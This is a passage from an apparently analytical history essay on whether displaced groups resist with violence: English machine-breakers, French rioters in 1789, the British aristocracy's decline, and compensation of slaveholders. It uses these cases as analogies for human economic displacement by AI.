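The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so they would account for 0.40 riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.31. But the margin of error is wide, and even at its low end, about 3.2 riots per machine, the machines would account for nearly two-thirds of the riots.

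Poor records explain part of the gap between 0.4 and 6.4. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. Many parishes that appear to have had no machines did have them, so the simple comparison understates the effect.

Soil may also have affected riots for reasons unrelated to machines. Wheat districts may have had larger farms and more labourers who lost their jobs every winter, and who might have rioted anyway. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to population density, the share of farm workers, the amount of land under cereals, spending on the poor, or unrest before 1830. These checks are useful but incomplete, because the article does not compare farm size, the figures on poor relief cover only 1,251 parishes, and they found just 679 usable incidents from the seven decades before 1830. In a policy brief, *Rage against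 the machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2018) used different stand-ins, suitability for wheat and the availability of water power, and these also predicted both machines and riots. Machines very probably caused a substantial part of the unrest, but the estimated number of riots per machine is unreliable.

### Where labourers did not riot

During the largest wave of unrest in English history, 86 per cent of parishes had no riot. A doubling of the risk is a large effect, but even among parishes with a recorded threshing machine, about 74 per cent had no riot.

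Threshing machines led to less rioting where labourers could more easily find other work. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the closer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The machines also had a larger effect where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Without the commons, a family that lost its threshing wages had little else to live on.

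The policy brief also reports that machines were associated with less unrest in parishes with more generous poor relief. All three findings come from simple comparisons, because the soil method is too imprecise for half the parishes. Towns, commons and poor relief also differed between regions for many reasons, so the findings are only suggestive.

In West Sussex, labourers began destroying the machines nearly 40 years after the first one arrived, so the machines do not explain the timing either. By 1830 there had been a wet summer and a poor harvest, and news had come of revolutions in France and Belgium. Griffin stresses a court case in Kent, where magistrates could have transported the first machine-breakers to Australia for seven years but sentenced them to four days in jail. Labourers elsewhere took this as a vindication, and protest then spread quickly. This supports Tilly's emphasis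 on opportunity, since the labourers' grievance was decades old and the apparent risk of acting on it had suddenly fallen.

Some farmers helped the rioters. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were putting their machines out in the open for crowds to destroy. Small farmers could not afford the machines and disliked competing with neighbours who had them, and many hoped that the labourers would support them in demanding lower tithes, the dues they paid to the church. The rioters asked for higher wages and better poor relief as well as an end to the machines.

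The leniency ended after the government sent in the army. Judges passed 252 death sentences by Caprettini and Voth's count, although the authorities carried out few of them. Griffin counts 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and 505 people transported to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania.

### The handloom weavers

The weavers who worked at home on handlooms were a much larger displaced group than the croppers or framework knitters, and machines at first made them prosperous. From the 1770s, spinning machines produced enormous quantities of cheap yarn, which had to be woven by hand until weaving was mechanised too. Handloom weaving flourished in the 1780s and 1790s, and because it was easy to learn and needed little equipment, thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners.

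Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Davies's theory is that revolutions follow when a long period of improvement turns into sharp decline. By that theory, few groups in Britain had better reason to revolt.

The weavers mostly asked Parliament for help. In 1807, more than 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage, according to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*. Many small manufacturers wanted one too. Parliament set up a committee but did nothing useful. When weavers then held mass meetings in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead. A two-week strike won a 20 per cent rise, which the weavers lost when trade slackened in 1810.

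Many weavers concluded that they needed a Parliament that would listen to them. Fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote, and the law forbade workers to bargain collectively. Weavers' discontent helped prompt the demonstration for political reform at Manchester in August 1819, when perhaps 60,000 people gathered and troops broke up the crowd in the Peterloo Massacre. In the late 1830s and 1840s many weavers supported Chartism, the mass movement for votes for all men, but Parliament also rejected its three main petitions.

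The weavers did sometimes resist violently. A crowd burned down a Manchester factory with 24 power looms in 1792, and weavers took part in the Lancashire attacks of 1812. In April 1826, during a deep depression, crowds in east Lancashire attacked 21 factories and smashed about 1,000 power looms in three days, doing more damage than the county's Luddites had. But these outbreaks were short and years apart, and between them the weavers grew poorer without destroying much.

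One reason may be that the weavers lost their livelihood gradually. A halving over fourteen years is terrible, but it amounts to a loss of about 5 per cent a year, whereas a threshing machine could take away half of a labourer's winter income in one season. This loosely fits Powell's emphasis on the speed of decline, but weavers and farm labourers differed in many other ways.

The weavers also had no obvious target in the early years. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, notes that their distress began while the power loom was still at an early stage. Weekly wages fell from 21 to 14 shillings between 1802 and 1809. Overcrowding in the trade and wartime disruption must account for much of this early fall, and power looms mattered more later. The weavers' acceptance of lower pay even delayed the spread of the looms, because manufacturers saved little by replacing workers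 who earned so little.

Hobsbawm argues that employers tended to install machines in good years, when most people had work and opposition was weak. By the next slump, new workers were running the machines, and the old hand workers were outside the factory and could no longer put pressure on employers by withholding their labour. Croppers resisted for longer because they were few, highly skilled and hard to do without even after some of the work had been mechanised. This leverage distinguished them from the weavers more than the size of their losses did.

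The weavers used lawful politics for decades but received no minimum wage, compensation or vote. They had also seen soldiers fire on a meeting. Their restraint should therefore not count as successful accommodation.

### France in 1789

Before the Revolution, French workers broke machines less often than English workers did. In the summer of 1789, they broke them on a scale comparable to that of the Midlands Luddites, but in only a few months.

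On 14 July 1789, as Parisians stormed the Bastille, 200 to 300 wool workers from the town of Darnétal pushed past the troops guarding the bridges at Rouen, the centre of the Norman textile industry. They went from workshop to workshop destroying English-style machines. At one firm they smashed thirty before employees armed by the owners drove them off. By the time the unrest ended in October, crowds in and around Rouen had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. The city militia killed five rioters in July, and the authorities hanged six people for their part in the riot of 3–4 August.

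Horn reports that fewer than 30 per cent of the people arrested for machine-breaking worked in textiles. Farm day labourers were the largest single occupation, at 15 per cent, and the rest included soldiers and prostitutes. The crowds also attacked tax offices, and the unrest had begun as food riots. Rouen shows how a revolution can turn a grievance about machines into mass destruction, but the unrest there is a poor measure of how many people the machines had harmed.

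In Troyes, a textile city in Champagne, the violence went further. Bread was short, and placards accused the mayor, Claude Huez, of favouring machines. On 9 September a crowd murdered him in public and mutilated his body, then attacked the homes of officials and leading citizens and wrecked the few spinning machines they found. English workers broke machines far more often but rarely killed anyone.

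The metalworkers of Saint-Étienne, near Lyon, had a narrower aim. An entrepreneur named Jacques Sauvade had spent six years developing a workshop where water-powered rollers and stamping dies would make forks, buckles and locks. On 1 September, local fork-makers gathered outside. Sauvade promised to delay the project until people believed it would create jobs, and gave the mayor two essential parts of the machinery for safekeeping. By the next morning the parts had disappeared, and a crowd dismantled the machines and burned the workshop. The troops arrived too late, possibly on purpose. Sauvade was willing to bargain, but the fork-makers had no reason to trust that the delay would last, which is an example of the commitment problem.

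### Did breaking machines work?

Nobody stopped industrialisation by breaking machines. In particular places and trades, though, machine-breakers often won a delay.

| Place and date of attacks | Machine | When it came into wider use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somerset, 1776 and 1781 | Spinning jenny | Late 1780s | Griffin |
| Leicester, 1787 | Mechanised spinning | About a generation later | Horn |
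| Wiltshire, 1799–1802 | Gig mill, for finishing cloth | After 1815 | Horn |
| Southern England, 1830–32 | Threshing machine | Around 1840 or later | Griffin |

The farm labourers, who had the least organisation and bargaining power of these groups, had the clearest success. Their wage gains soon disappeared, but threshing machines stayed out of general use for about a decade in many districts. Horn puts the delay at a generation or more across most of southern England. The riots may also have helped bring about the electoral reform of 1832.

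In the abstract of their discussion paper *Rage Against the Machines*, Voth and Caprettini (2017) reported that technology adoption and patenting both slowed "for decades thereafter" in areas with riots. The claim appears again in the 2018 policy brief, along with the finding that patenting rose with distance from the riots, a pattern absent before 1830. Caprettini and Voth did not include the claim in the abstract or main text of their 2020 article. They may have cut it because the journal publishes short articles, so its absence doesn't mean they retracted it. But the claim that the riots held back invention in general now rests on the unpublished versions. The claim that the riots delayed threshing machines has better support, because historians reached that conclusion separately.

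Why the machines did not come back into use is less certain. Some farmers may have been afraid, since those who repaired or replaced their machines risked arson for years afterwards. The machines may also have been worth little to them. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, wrote after the riots that using threshing machines was "by no means a profitable concern", and farmers paid local taxes to support the labourers the machines put out of work. Hobsbawm thought it impossible to tell how much of the success was due to the rioters and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines. If the employers' reluctance made the difference, violence worked best where employers had the least reason to resist it.

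Machine-breaking was less effective against the power loom, which saved factory owners more and had the government's firm support. Workers broke a thousand looms in 1826, but this did not save handloom weaving.

Horn argues that machine-breaking had a greater effect in France than in England because French manufacturers could not rely on the state for protection. In England, crowds in Lancashire destroyed the machines of James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny. He moved to Nottinghamshire even though it was notorious for machine-breaking, apparently confident that he would be protected. In Troyes, the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning the day after the mayor was murdered, although the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Textile firms there quietly dropped their plans to buy English machines and turned to linen and fine hand-woven cotton. Most French textile manufacturers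 postponed mechanisation until Napoleon took power in 1799. By 1815 France was about a generation behind England in industrial technology, and Horn considers fear of the crowd an important cause.

Other historians disagree. Charles Ballot concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to machines in France, since the authorities punished the later attacks severely and compensated the owners, and Frank Manuel agreed. Horn's best evidence is what manufacturers and officials wrote at the time, but some of them had reasons to exaggerate. In a petition asking the National Assembly for money, for example, the manufacturers of Troyes blamed riots for their lack of investment. French industry also suffered from English competition after a trade treaty in 1786, then from revolution and more than twenty years of war. Horn has shown that fear delayed machines in several important towns,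 but not that it put the whole country a generation behind. Separating fear from the other causes would require comparing French towns that had attacks with similar towns that did not, before and after 1789.

Fork-making in Saint-Étienne and Mirecourt allows a small comparison of this kind. Sauvade spent two years demanding compensation and received 1,500 livres for a workshop in which 5,000 had been invested. Sauvade then moved the business from Saint-Étienne to Mirecourt, in eastern France, where the metalworkers accepted machines. Fork-making flourished there well into the nineteenth century but died out in Saint-Étienne, where the fork-makers had won.

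## Did the British aristocracy give way peacefully?

The landowners in the Parliament that made frame-breaking a hanging offence belonged to a class that later lost much of its own land and power. In 1870 this class consisted of about 7,000 men and their families, according to *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, a London Review of Books review of David Cannadine's history of the class. They owned around three-quarters of the land in England and Wales, held most seats in the House of Commons and nearly all those in the House of Lords, and ran the counties as magistrates. Within sixty years they had lost most of this without fighting a war in England to keep it.

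Barnett's argument depends on this case more than any other. The claim that the aristocracy gave way peacefully is fairly accurate for England, although soldiers played some part, but it is a poor description of Ireland, where many of the same families owned land.

### The Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. In some boroughs with hardly any inhabitants, a patron, often a large landowner, chose the two MPs. Most of the big industrial towns had no MPs. The Whigs, who were as aristocratic as their Tory opponents, wanted to move seats from the near-empty boroughs to the towns and counties and to give the vote to more property owners. Their prime minister, Earl Grey, told the Lords that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

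The bill passed its main Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey called an election and won it easily, but the Lords rejected the bill that autumn. Crowds then burned Nottingham Castle, which belonged to the Duke of Newcastle, and much of central Bristol, where cavalry killed rioters. In May 1832 Grey resigned and unrest spread through the Midlands and the North. King William IV gave up trying to install a Tory government and promised to create enough new peers to pass the bill. Tory peers let it through rather than lose their majority in the Lords.

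In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used the Swing riots to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that fear of revolution drives reform. The riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was effectively a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They checked whether the Whigs and their few Radical allies gained more seats where more riots had occurred nearby, allowing for how each constituency had voted before, whether a patron controlled it and what work people did there.

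The average Whig share of a constituency's seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent, a gain of 13.7 points. To estimate how much of this the riots caused, Aidt and Franck compared all constituencies, then matched those that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none. They also used walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent as an instrumental variable. The riots began there and spread along the roads, so places farther away had fewer of them for reasons unconnected with local politics. Each extra day's walk was associated with 1.03 fewer riots and a Whig share 2.60 points lower, which implies that each riot raised the Whig share by about 2.5 points (2.60 / 1.03).

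| Method | Estimated effect of riots on the Whig share | Implied rise in the average Whig share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of all constituencies | 0.47 points per riot | 4.5 points |
| Matching of similar constituencies | 14 points where there was more than one riot | 11 points |
| Distance from Sevenoaks | 2.53 points per riot | 24 points |

The figures on the right multiply the per-riot estimates by 9.5, the average number of riots near a constituency. Aidt and Franck say the lowest estimate explains about half of the Whig gain, but it is 4.5 points, only about a third of the 13.7-point gain. The highest implies that the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots, which is hard to believe. Distance from Sevenoaks, the instrument for the riots, is also roughly distance from London and from France. Aidt and Franck adjust for links with London, but when they add latitude and longitude,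 distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicts the riots well enough to be a good instrument, although a test designed for weak instruments still finds an effect.

The better reason to believe the riots had some effect is that they do not predict how the same constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835. Something changed in those places in 1831, and the riots are the obvious candidate.

It is less clear that the riots frightened the aristocracy. The voters were mostly tenant farmers and townspeople, although patrons still controlled many seats. The rioting labourers had no vote and did not get one in 1832. Aidt and Franck think voters feared an alliance between the labourers and radicals who wanted far more than the Whigs were offering, and hoped a limited reform would prevent it.

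*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, a later article by Aidt and Franck, examines how MPs voted in March 1831, when the reform bill won a majority of one. Violence in the countryside near an MP's constituency made no difference to the MP's vote. Violence in towns had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Self-interest also mattered more, since MPs from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to support the bill. Most MPs did not live in the places they represented, which may be why burning hayricks influenced their voters but not them. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would eventually have reformed itself anyway, but not as early as 1832.

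The landowners also lost much less from the reform than they had feared. According to the London Review of Books' *Aspects of Aristocracy*, the Whigs put themselves at the head of the new system and relied on deference to keep them there. Peers continued to fill cabinets. According to First Things' *Aristocrats at Bay*, Cannadine thinks the nobility and gentry were as powerful around 1875 as they had ever been. The 1832 Act is therefore weak evidence about how a ruling class behaves when it really loses power.

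### Losing the money, then the veto

The Corn Laws had kept grain prices up since 1815 by restricting imports. Manufacturers campaigned against them with meetings, pamphlets and votes, and the Irish potato famine gave the Conservative prime minister, Robert Peel, an urgent reason to repeal them in 1846. About two-thirds of Conservative MPs voted against Peel. Aidt and Franck note that many of them worried that the 1832 Act had strengthened the free-trading manufacturers. They lost the vote, turned Peel out of office and split the party. The London Review of Books' *Crown, Church and Constitution* describes what remained as a party of the landed elite, out of touch with industrial Britain. That party stayed in Parliament, and repeal did landowners little harm at first because grain prices held up for another generation.

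Agricultural prices fell in the 1870s, when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the Americas, soon followed by meat. By the mid-1890s the price of wheat had fallen by roughly half. German landowners got tariffs in 1879, but British landowners would have had to persuade an urban electorate to pay more for bread. They had no crowd to disperse or minister to blame, so they cut rents, borrowed, and sold paintings. An 1882 Act also let them sell land that family settlements had tied up for generations.

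Taxes followed in 1894, when a Liberal government introduced a graduated duty on estates at death, with a top rate of 8 per cent. The top rate rose to 40 per cent by 1919 and later passed 65 per cent. Landowners protested, voted against the duties and hired good lawyers to reduce what they owed.

The aristocracy's sharpest political loss came in 1911. Two years earlier the Chancellor, David Lloyd George, had proposed taxes on land values and high incomes to pay for pensions and warships, and the Lords had broken convention by rejecting the budget. The Liberals fought two elections in 1910 and stayed in office with Irish and Labour support. George V promised, as William IV had, to create enough peers to outvote the opposition. In August 1911 the Lords voted by 131 to 114 to give up their veto. They could now delay a money bill for a month and most other bills for about two years. The minority,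 nicknamed "ditchers" because they had vowed to die in the last ditch, did not respond to the defeat with violence.

Landowners had already begun to sell. Bentley (1990), in *Babbled of green fields*, a review of Cannadine, dates the mass sales to 1910–1922. Lloyd George's threats to redistribute land persuaded many owners to sell while they could, and after the war tenants with wartime profits were often ready to buy. The widely repeated estimate that a quarter of England changed hands between about 1910 and 1924 comes from a 1925 *Estates Gazette* article. The reviewer in the London Review of Books reasonably asks who wrote the article and how the writer knew.

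None of these losses led English landowners to destroy property or kill anyone. For most of the period they had no need to, because until 1911 they could block or amend much of the legislation they disliked.

### Why so few of them fought

Many landowners made money from the industrial and urban growth that was supposed to ruin them. In Britain the owner of a field generally owned the coal under it, and could collect a royalty on every ton without running a mine. The Marquesses of Bute did this in South Wales and built the docks at Cardiff to export the coal. When the state took over coal royalties in 1938, it paid the owners about £66 million. The Grosvenor family, later Dukes of Westminster, owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia. Squires who had only farmland, such as 2,000 acres of wheat in Norfolk, lacked these sources of income and were ruined first.

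Other aristocrats chose what Hirschman called "exit" and looked for money and positions elsewhere. Around 1900 a number of peers married the daughters of American millionaires, exchanging a title for a fortune. Some took seats on company boards or minor colonial governorships. Both parties also gave peerages to rich businessmen, which made it harder to tell whether the old elite or the new one was winning. According to The New York Review of Books, some old families did well out of the creation of new titles, and by 1941 nine members of the Cecil family sat in the Lords.

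The decline was also slow. The two major constitutional defeats came 79 years apart, and each left the landowners with too much to risk in a fight, as Powell's model predicts. A peer who took up arms over the price of wheat in 1846 would have risked his estate, his seat in the Lords and quite possibly a place in the cabinet.

Daniel Ziblatt offers a more political explanation in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017), arguing that old elites accepted democracy where they had a strong party that could win elections and fought it where they did not. His main example in a Harvard Gazette interview about the book, *The rocky road to democracy* (2017), is Lord Salisbury, a great landowner and three times prime minister. In the 1860s Salisbury thought that giving workers the vote would ruin families like his own. By the 1880s he still disliked democracy but was working closely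 with party agents who studied the voters district by district, backed by a mass organisation. In 1884 he used the House of Lords to hold up a further extension of the vote until the Liberals agreed to redraw the constituencies, and the Conservatives then governed for most of the next twenty years.

German conservatives failed to build such a party in the 1890s. Interest groups controlled the right-wing grassroots, and Ziblatt argues that this weakness later helped Hitler come to power.

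Bond market data offer some support. Aditya Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the 1832 reform and fell afterward. The Harvard Magazine's *Review of Daniel Ziblatt* reports that the later Reform Acts hardly affected the rate, which Ziblatt takes as a sign that the elite had learned to compete for votes. Investors may instead have noticed that the first reform had not harmed property. The contrast with Germany is also hard to attribute to parties alone, since Germany lost a world war and went through hyperinflation before its democracy collapsed.

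### Why owning the land was not enough

Beren Millidge, from whom Barnett took the analogy, was more interested in why the aristocrats lost their lead than in whether they suffered. They entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the country's capital and controlling its government. Owning capital was not enough to keep them on top, though some people hope it will be enough for humans in an economy run by AI.

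Millidge's explanation starts with the rent landlords could charge. A farm's yield was predictable and land was scarce, so a landlord knew what a tenant could pay and could charge nearly all of it. A factory used little land for what it produced, and its owner knew much better than the landlord what the site was worth. Landlords competed with one another, and people who could run a mill were scarcer than sites for one, so the manufacturer paid the going rate for land and kept the remaining profit.

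Landowners could have sold their land and invested in industry, but they could not have owned part of every firm. Most of the growth came from new firms, many of which began with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, so there was often no stake for landowners to buy. Those who did invest usually had to leave decisions to managers who understood the business. Even a small loss of wealth to newcomers compounds, as the earlier calculation with 99 per cent shares showed.

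All this is convincing about the landowners' share of the wealth, but it explains their loss of power less well. Manufacturing and trade had overtaken farming long before 1880, when landowners still dominated the cabinet and the Commons. They lost political power because a wider electorate chose governments that taxed them and took away their veto.

Coal also fits poorly with Millidge's argument. The Butes understood mining no better than the mining companies did, but they took a share of the new economy's income for over a century because they owned something the companies could not do without.

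### Force in England, and war over land in Ireland

The Whigs who reformed Parliament also used troops to put down the Swing riots, with the Tories' tacit support. Neither this suppression nor the killings at Peterloo and Bristol was a landowners' revolt, but landowners had little need to revolt when they could call on the army.

By the strikes of 1911, it was harder to say who was responsible for the violence. Troops shot dead two people in Liverpool and two in Llanelli, but a largely middle-class Liberal government had sent them. Some on the right thought the government's response was too soft. *The lure of violence* (Saluppo 2025) describes the private strike-breaking forces that formed afterwards. One of them, the Volunteer Police Force, later the Civilian Force, went to the docks in 1912 in uniform and carrying sticks. The Duke of Abercorn proposed adding an associated company for men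 who had served in India.

Ireland was much more violent. Harvests failed and farm prices fell there in the late 1870s, and tenants who could not pay their rent faced eviction. In 1879 Michael Davitt and Charles Stewart Parnell set up the Irish National Land League, which organised tenants to withhold rent and to shun anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. Its most famous target, a land agent in Mayo named Captain Boycott, gave the tactic its name. Other people burned hay, maimed cattle and shot landlords and their agents, including Lord Mountmorres, who was killed in 1880. Police counted more than 4,000 agrarian offences in 1881, many of them threatening letters. That year the government jailed Parnell and other leaders without trial and gave courts the power to set fair rents.

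In this conflict the tenants, the rising side, did most of the killing. The landlords relied on eviction, which was legal and enforced by armed police.

The British state eventually bought the Irish landlords out. Under a series of Land Purchase Acts from 1885, it lent tenants the money to buy their farms. Under the most generous act, passed in 1903, landlords received cash and a 12 per cent bonus from the Treasury, while tenants repaid the loan over 68½ years in instalments that were usually lower than their old rent. In 1870 about 3 per cent of Irish farmers owned their land. By the First World War most owned it or were buying it.

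Cash at the time of sale avoids the commitment problem, because the landlord need not trust anyone to keep paying. Parliament had compensated its slaveholders in much the same way in the 1830s. But the offer of 1903 followed more than twenty years of rent strikes and intimidation, which had made Irish estates unpleasant to own and difficult to sell to anyone except the tenants. Landlords accepted a good price for estates they could no longer easily keep. The sales did not protect everyone, and Irish republicans burned well over 200 country houses between 1920 and 1923. Landowners "were expropriated in Ireland", according to The New York Review of Books, but that describes the families caught in the civil war better than those who had sold in 1903.

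### Ulster, 1912–1914

In 1893 the Lords rejected a bill for Home Rule, meaning self-government for Ireland within the United Kingdom, by 419 votes to 41. They did not need armed resistance while they could vote such bills down. After 1911 they could only delay them, and the Home Rule bill that the Liberals introduced in 1912 was due to become law in 1914. The Lords had just given up their lawful means of stopping the change they most opposed. Fearon expected trouble when one concession abruptly alters what a group can prevent.

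Protestants in Ulster, who did not want a parliament in Dublin with a Catholic majority, drilled openly and in 1913 formed the Ulster Volunteer Force. Their leaders prepared a provisional government. In March 1914 nearly 60 cavalry officers at the Curragh camp, near Dublin, said they would rather leave the army than march against Ulster. One night in April, ships brought in about 25,000 rifles that unionists had bought in Hamburg, according to *From imperial rebels to pledged defenders of the realm* in History Ireland.

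Some of the grandest people in Britain backed the resistance in Ulster. Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, told a huge crowd at Blenheim Palace in 1912 that he would support it whatever lengths it went to. In March 1913 Lord Willoughby de Broke, one of the ditchers, founded the British League for the Support of Ulster and the Union. According to Fleming's *The Conservative Right, Ulster Unionism, and the Partition of Ireland*, the Duke of Bedford chaired the League, which claimed the support of 100 peers and 120 MPs. Its members recruited former officers for the Ulster force and helped transport its arms.

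It is unclear how far they would have gone. Fleming finds no evidence for Willoughby de Broke's claim to have 7,000 volunteers in Britain, and describes him as a marginal figure who struggled to get even fellow ditchers to support the League in public. Many right-wing Conservatives would not sign anything that hinted at armed resistance. In Ulster, the Belfast middle class, not the landlords, had been in charge of the movement since 1904. The historian Alvin Jackson thinks the gun-running may have mattered as much for publicity as for anything more tangible. In July 1914 Willoughby de Broke privately conceded that partition would be acceptable if it averted civil war.

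Bonar Law may have been bluffing to force an election. Ziblatt, whom Saluppo quotes, allows that it could all have been "high-stakes playacting", but still calls it "a case of a democratic disaster averted". Saluppo suspects that Conservative leaders overestimated their ability to keep control. The threat was never tested, because war broke out in Europe in August and the government suspended Home Rule. On the scale of resistance used for the other cases, British peers went as far as helping others prepare for civil war against an elected government, but no further.

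The crisis is also a problem for the theory about strong parties. The Conservatives of 1912 had the organisation that Ziblatt credits with moderating Salisbury, but they had lost three general elections in a row. A party machine seems to reconcile an old elite to democracy while the party is winning elections, and perhaps for some time after it starts losing, but not indefinitely.

These aristocrats were defending the Union, the empire and Protestant Ulster against Home Rule, which would not have made most English peers any poorer. Cannadine treats die-hard politics as a response to decline, and this view has some support, since Willoughby de Broke went from defending the Lords' veto to campaigning for Ulster in under two years. But the episode shows a declining elite willing to risk violence over its country's constitution, and is much weaker evidence that landowners would have fought over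 money.

### Rich without ruling

By the later twentieth century the old families had little formal power left outside the royal court, a few prestigious regiments and part of the Foreign Office. Elected councils had taken over the counties. Some aristocrats reacted by turning to extreme politics. Sir Oswald Mosley, a baronet, led the British fascists, and a few others became communists, but most aristocrats settled for honorary posts.

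Aristocrats kept their wealth longer than their political power, though some kept far more of it than others. Most of the small squires had gone by the 1920s. The great landowners who held on until about 1960 did well again, thanks to profitable farming, paying visitors, tax lawyers and a booming market in old paintings. When the London Review of Books discussed Cannadine in 1990, the Duke of Buccleuch still divided the year between three country seats and a London house, but he had no political influence.

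Historians disagree about when the aristocracy began to lose its wealth. In Bentley's summary of Cannadine, it "went broke" in the last two decades of Victoria's reign, well before the date that Bond and Morton give for hereditary peers. The dates differ partly because peers were richer than squires and had more to fall back on. The records may also explain some of the difference, because official valuations at death left out land until 1898 and most entailed estates until 1926. Anyone relying on them could easily miss a fall in land values before the First World War.

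Rich families in England have moved back towards average wealth very slowly. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed 18,869 people with rare surnames through the probate records from 1858 to 2012, and estimated that between 70 and 75 per cent of a family's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passes to the next generation. At that rate, between 17 and 24 per cent is left after five generations, so a family that began 100 times as rich as a typical one would be only two or three times as rich. Those surnames belonged to rich families of every kind, however, and landed families with entailed estates may have kept their advantage longer.

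The historian F. M. L. Thompson argues that the landed families became part of a "reconstituted upper class" rather than vanishing. He is probably right about the families that stayed rich. But Cannadine's book describes thousands of individual cases with almost no general statistics, and the evidence about the other families is still largely anecdotal. Nobody has established how many of the 7,000 families of 1870 kept a comfortable income and how many lost nearly everything.

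## Which other ruling classes fought, and did compensation prevent it?

Britain's landowners lost their position over several generations, to cheap grain, taxes and elections. Slaveholders, samurai and Russia's serf-owning nobles depended on legal privileges that a government could abolish on a chosen date. Britain arranged payments for its slaveholders, Japan for its samurai and Russia for its nobles, while the slaveholders of the American South got nothing. Comparing these cases helps test whether money keeps a ruling class from fighting, although the classes also differed in what they could have won by force.

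### Britain buys out its slaveholders

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed around 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean. It granted their owners £20 million but gave no money to the people it freed. The owners' compensation was about 40 per cent of the British government's annual spending, and perhaps half of what they could have got by selling the people they held. The Act also made most of the freed people keep working for their old masters as unpaid "apprentices" for up to six years, a scheme that collapsed in 1838.

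Ministers first proposed a loan of £15 million. Slaveholders, who had friends and members in both houses of Parliament, bargained it into a larger grant. About half the money went to people living in Britain, many of whom had other investments and had never needed to live on a plantation.

Planters in the colonies had more to lose, and some of them turned to violence before the Act. At Christmas 1831, up to 60,000 enslaved Jamaicans revolted and killed 14 white people. Soldiers, militia and courts killed more than 500 enslaved people in response. White Jamaicans blamed missionaries for the revolt and tore down more than a dozen chapels. A few planters talked of joining the United States.

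British Caribbean planters could not have won a war of independence. They were a small minority on their islands, they relied on British troops to protect them from the people they enslaved, and they sold their sugar in a British market that tariffs kept open for them. The £20 million in compensation therefore probably did not prevent a rebellion. It did buy their cooperation, because owners in a colony could collect their money only after the colony's legislature had passed satisfactory laws to carry out abolition.

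### Why nobody bought out the American South

Slavery was making American slaveholders richer in 1860. Cotton accounted for more than half of the country's exports, and the price of enslaved people had risen steeply during the 1850s. The slaveholders faced a political threat, not displacement by a machine or rival industry. Abraham Lincoln had won the presidency without carrying any slave state, and his party wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories.

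Economic change contributed to the threat, since industry and immigration had given the free states most of the country's voters. But the slaveholders' business had not become obsolete, so their revolt is better evidence of how a ruling class reacts when a government may take its property than of how it reacts to becoming economically unnecessary.

Lincoln's party promised not to touch slavery where it already existed, and in early 1861, after seven states had left the Union, Congress approved a constitutional amendment to guarantee this. *Wealth, Slaveownership, and Fighting for the Confederacy* (Hall, Huff and Kuriwaki 2019) reports that the most committed secessionists had never believed such promises. Their distrust makes secession a plausible case of the commitment problem, since the slaveholders could expect the free states to keep growing and their own chance of winning a war never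 to improve.

The South's chance was real because it had state governments, militias and experienced officers, and it only had to make the North give up, not conquer it. As late as August 1864, Lincoln expected to lose the coming election to an opponent whose party wanted to negotiate. A Southern victory would have given the slaveholders their own country, with slavery in its constitution, while Jamaica's planters had no comparable prospect.

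Buying the freedom of nearly four million enslaved people at market value would have cost around $3 billion, about two-thirds of annual national income and almost fifty times annual federal spending. Britain's payment had come to about a twentieth of its national income. Cost alone does not explain the failure, though, because Japan later issued its samurai bonds worth nearly half of its national income. The war cost more than the slaves' market value and killed around 700,000 people.

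Slave owners in the states that stayed in the Union did not want to sell. Lincoln tried to start with Delaware, which had fewer than 1,800 enslaved people. He calculated in March 1862 that half a day's spending on the war would pay for all of them at $400 each, but the state's legislature would not agree. Most congressmen from the Union's slave states rejected a wider offer that summer. Many white people in these states feared living beside a free Black population more than they wanted the money, and they still thought that slavery might survive. The government paid owners, at up to $300 a person, only in the District of Columbia, where Congress could act without a state's consent. Owners in the states that refused lost their slaves within four years and received nothing.

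Delaware's slaveholders rejected compensation but did not rebel. Their state had little slavery to defend, and the Union army could easily reach it.

### Who fought for the Confederacy

According to an old saying, the Civil War was a rich man's war but a poor man's fight. Olson's free-rider argument gives some support to this, since a planter could hope to keep his slaves without risking his life. Confederate law made this easier by letting men pay substitutes to serve for them and by generally exempting from the draft one man on each plantation with twenty or more slaves.

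Hall and his co-authors tested the saying by linking the 1850 census, which covered 3.9 million free people in the eleven Confederate states, to the government's list of slaveholders from the same year and the rosters of the Confederate army. Owning any slaves was associated with 0.12 more soldiers per household, and each additional slave with another 0.017. Households that owned land also sent more men than those that did not, but the value of the land made almost no difference after accounting for slaveholding.

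Most soldiers nevertheless came from families that owned no slaves. Only about 22 per cent of free households owned slaves. By the same count, about 411,000 households without slaves supplied a soldier, more than twice the number of all slaveholding households. These figures are rough, because many men shared a name and the researchers could not always tell which of them had enlisted.

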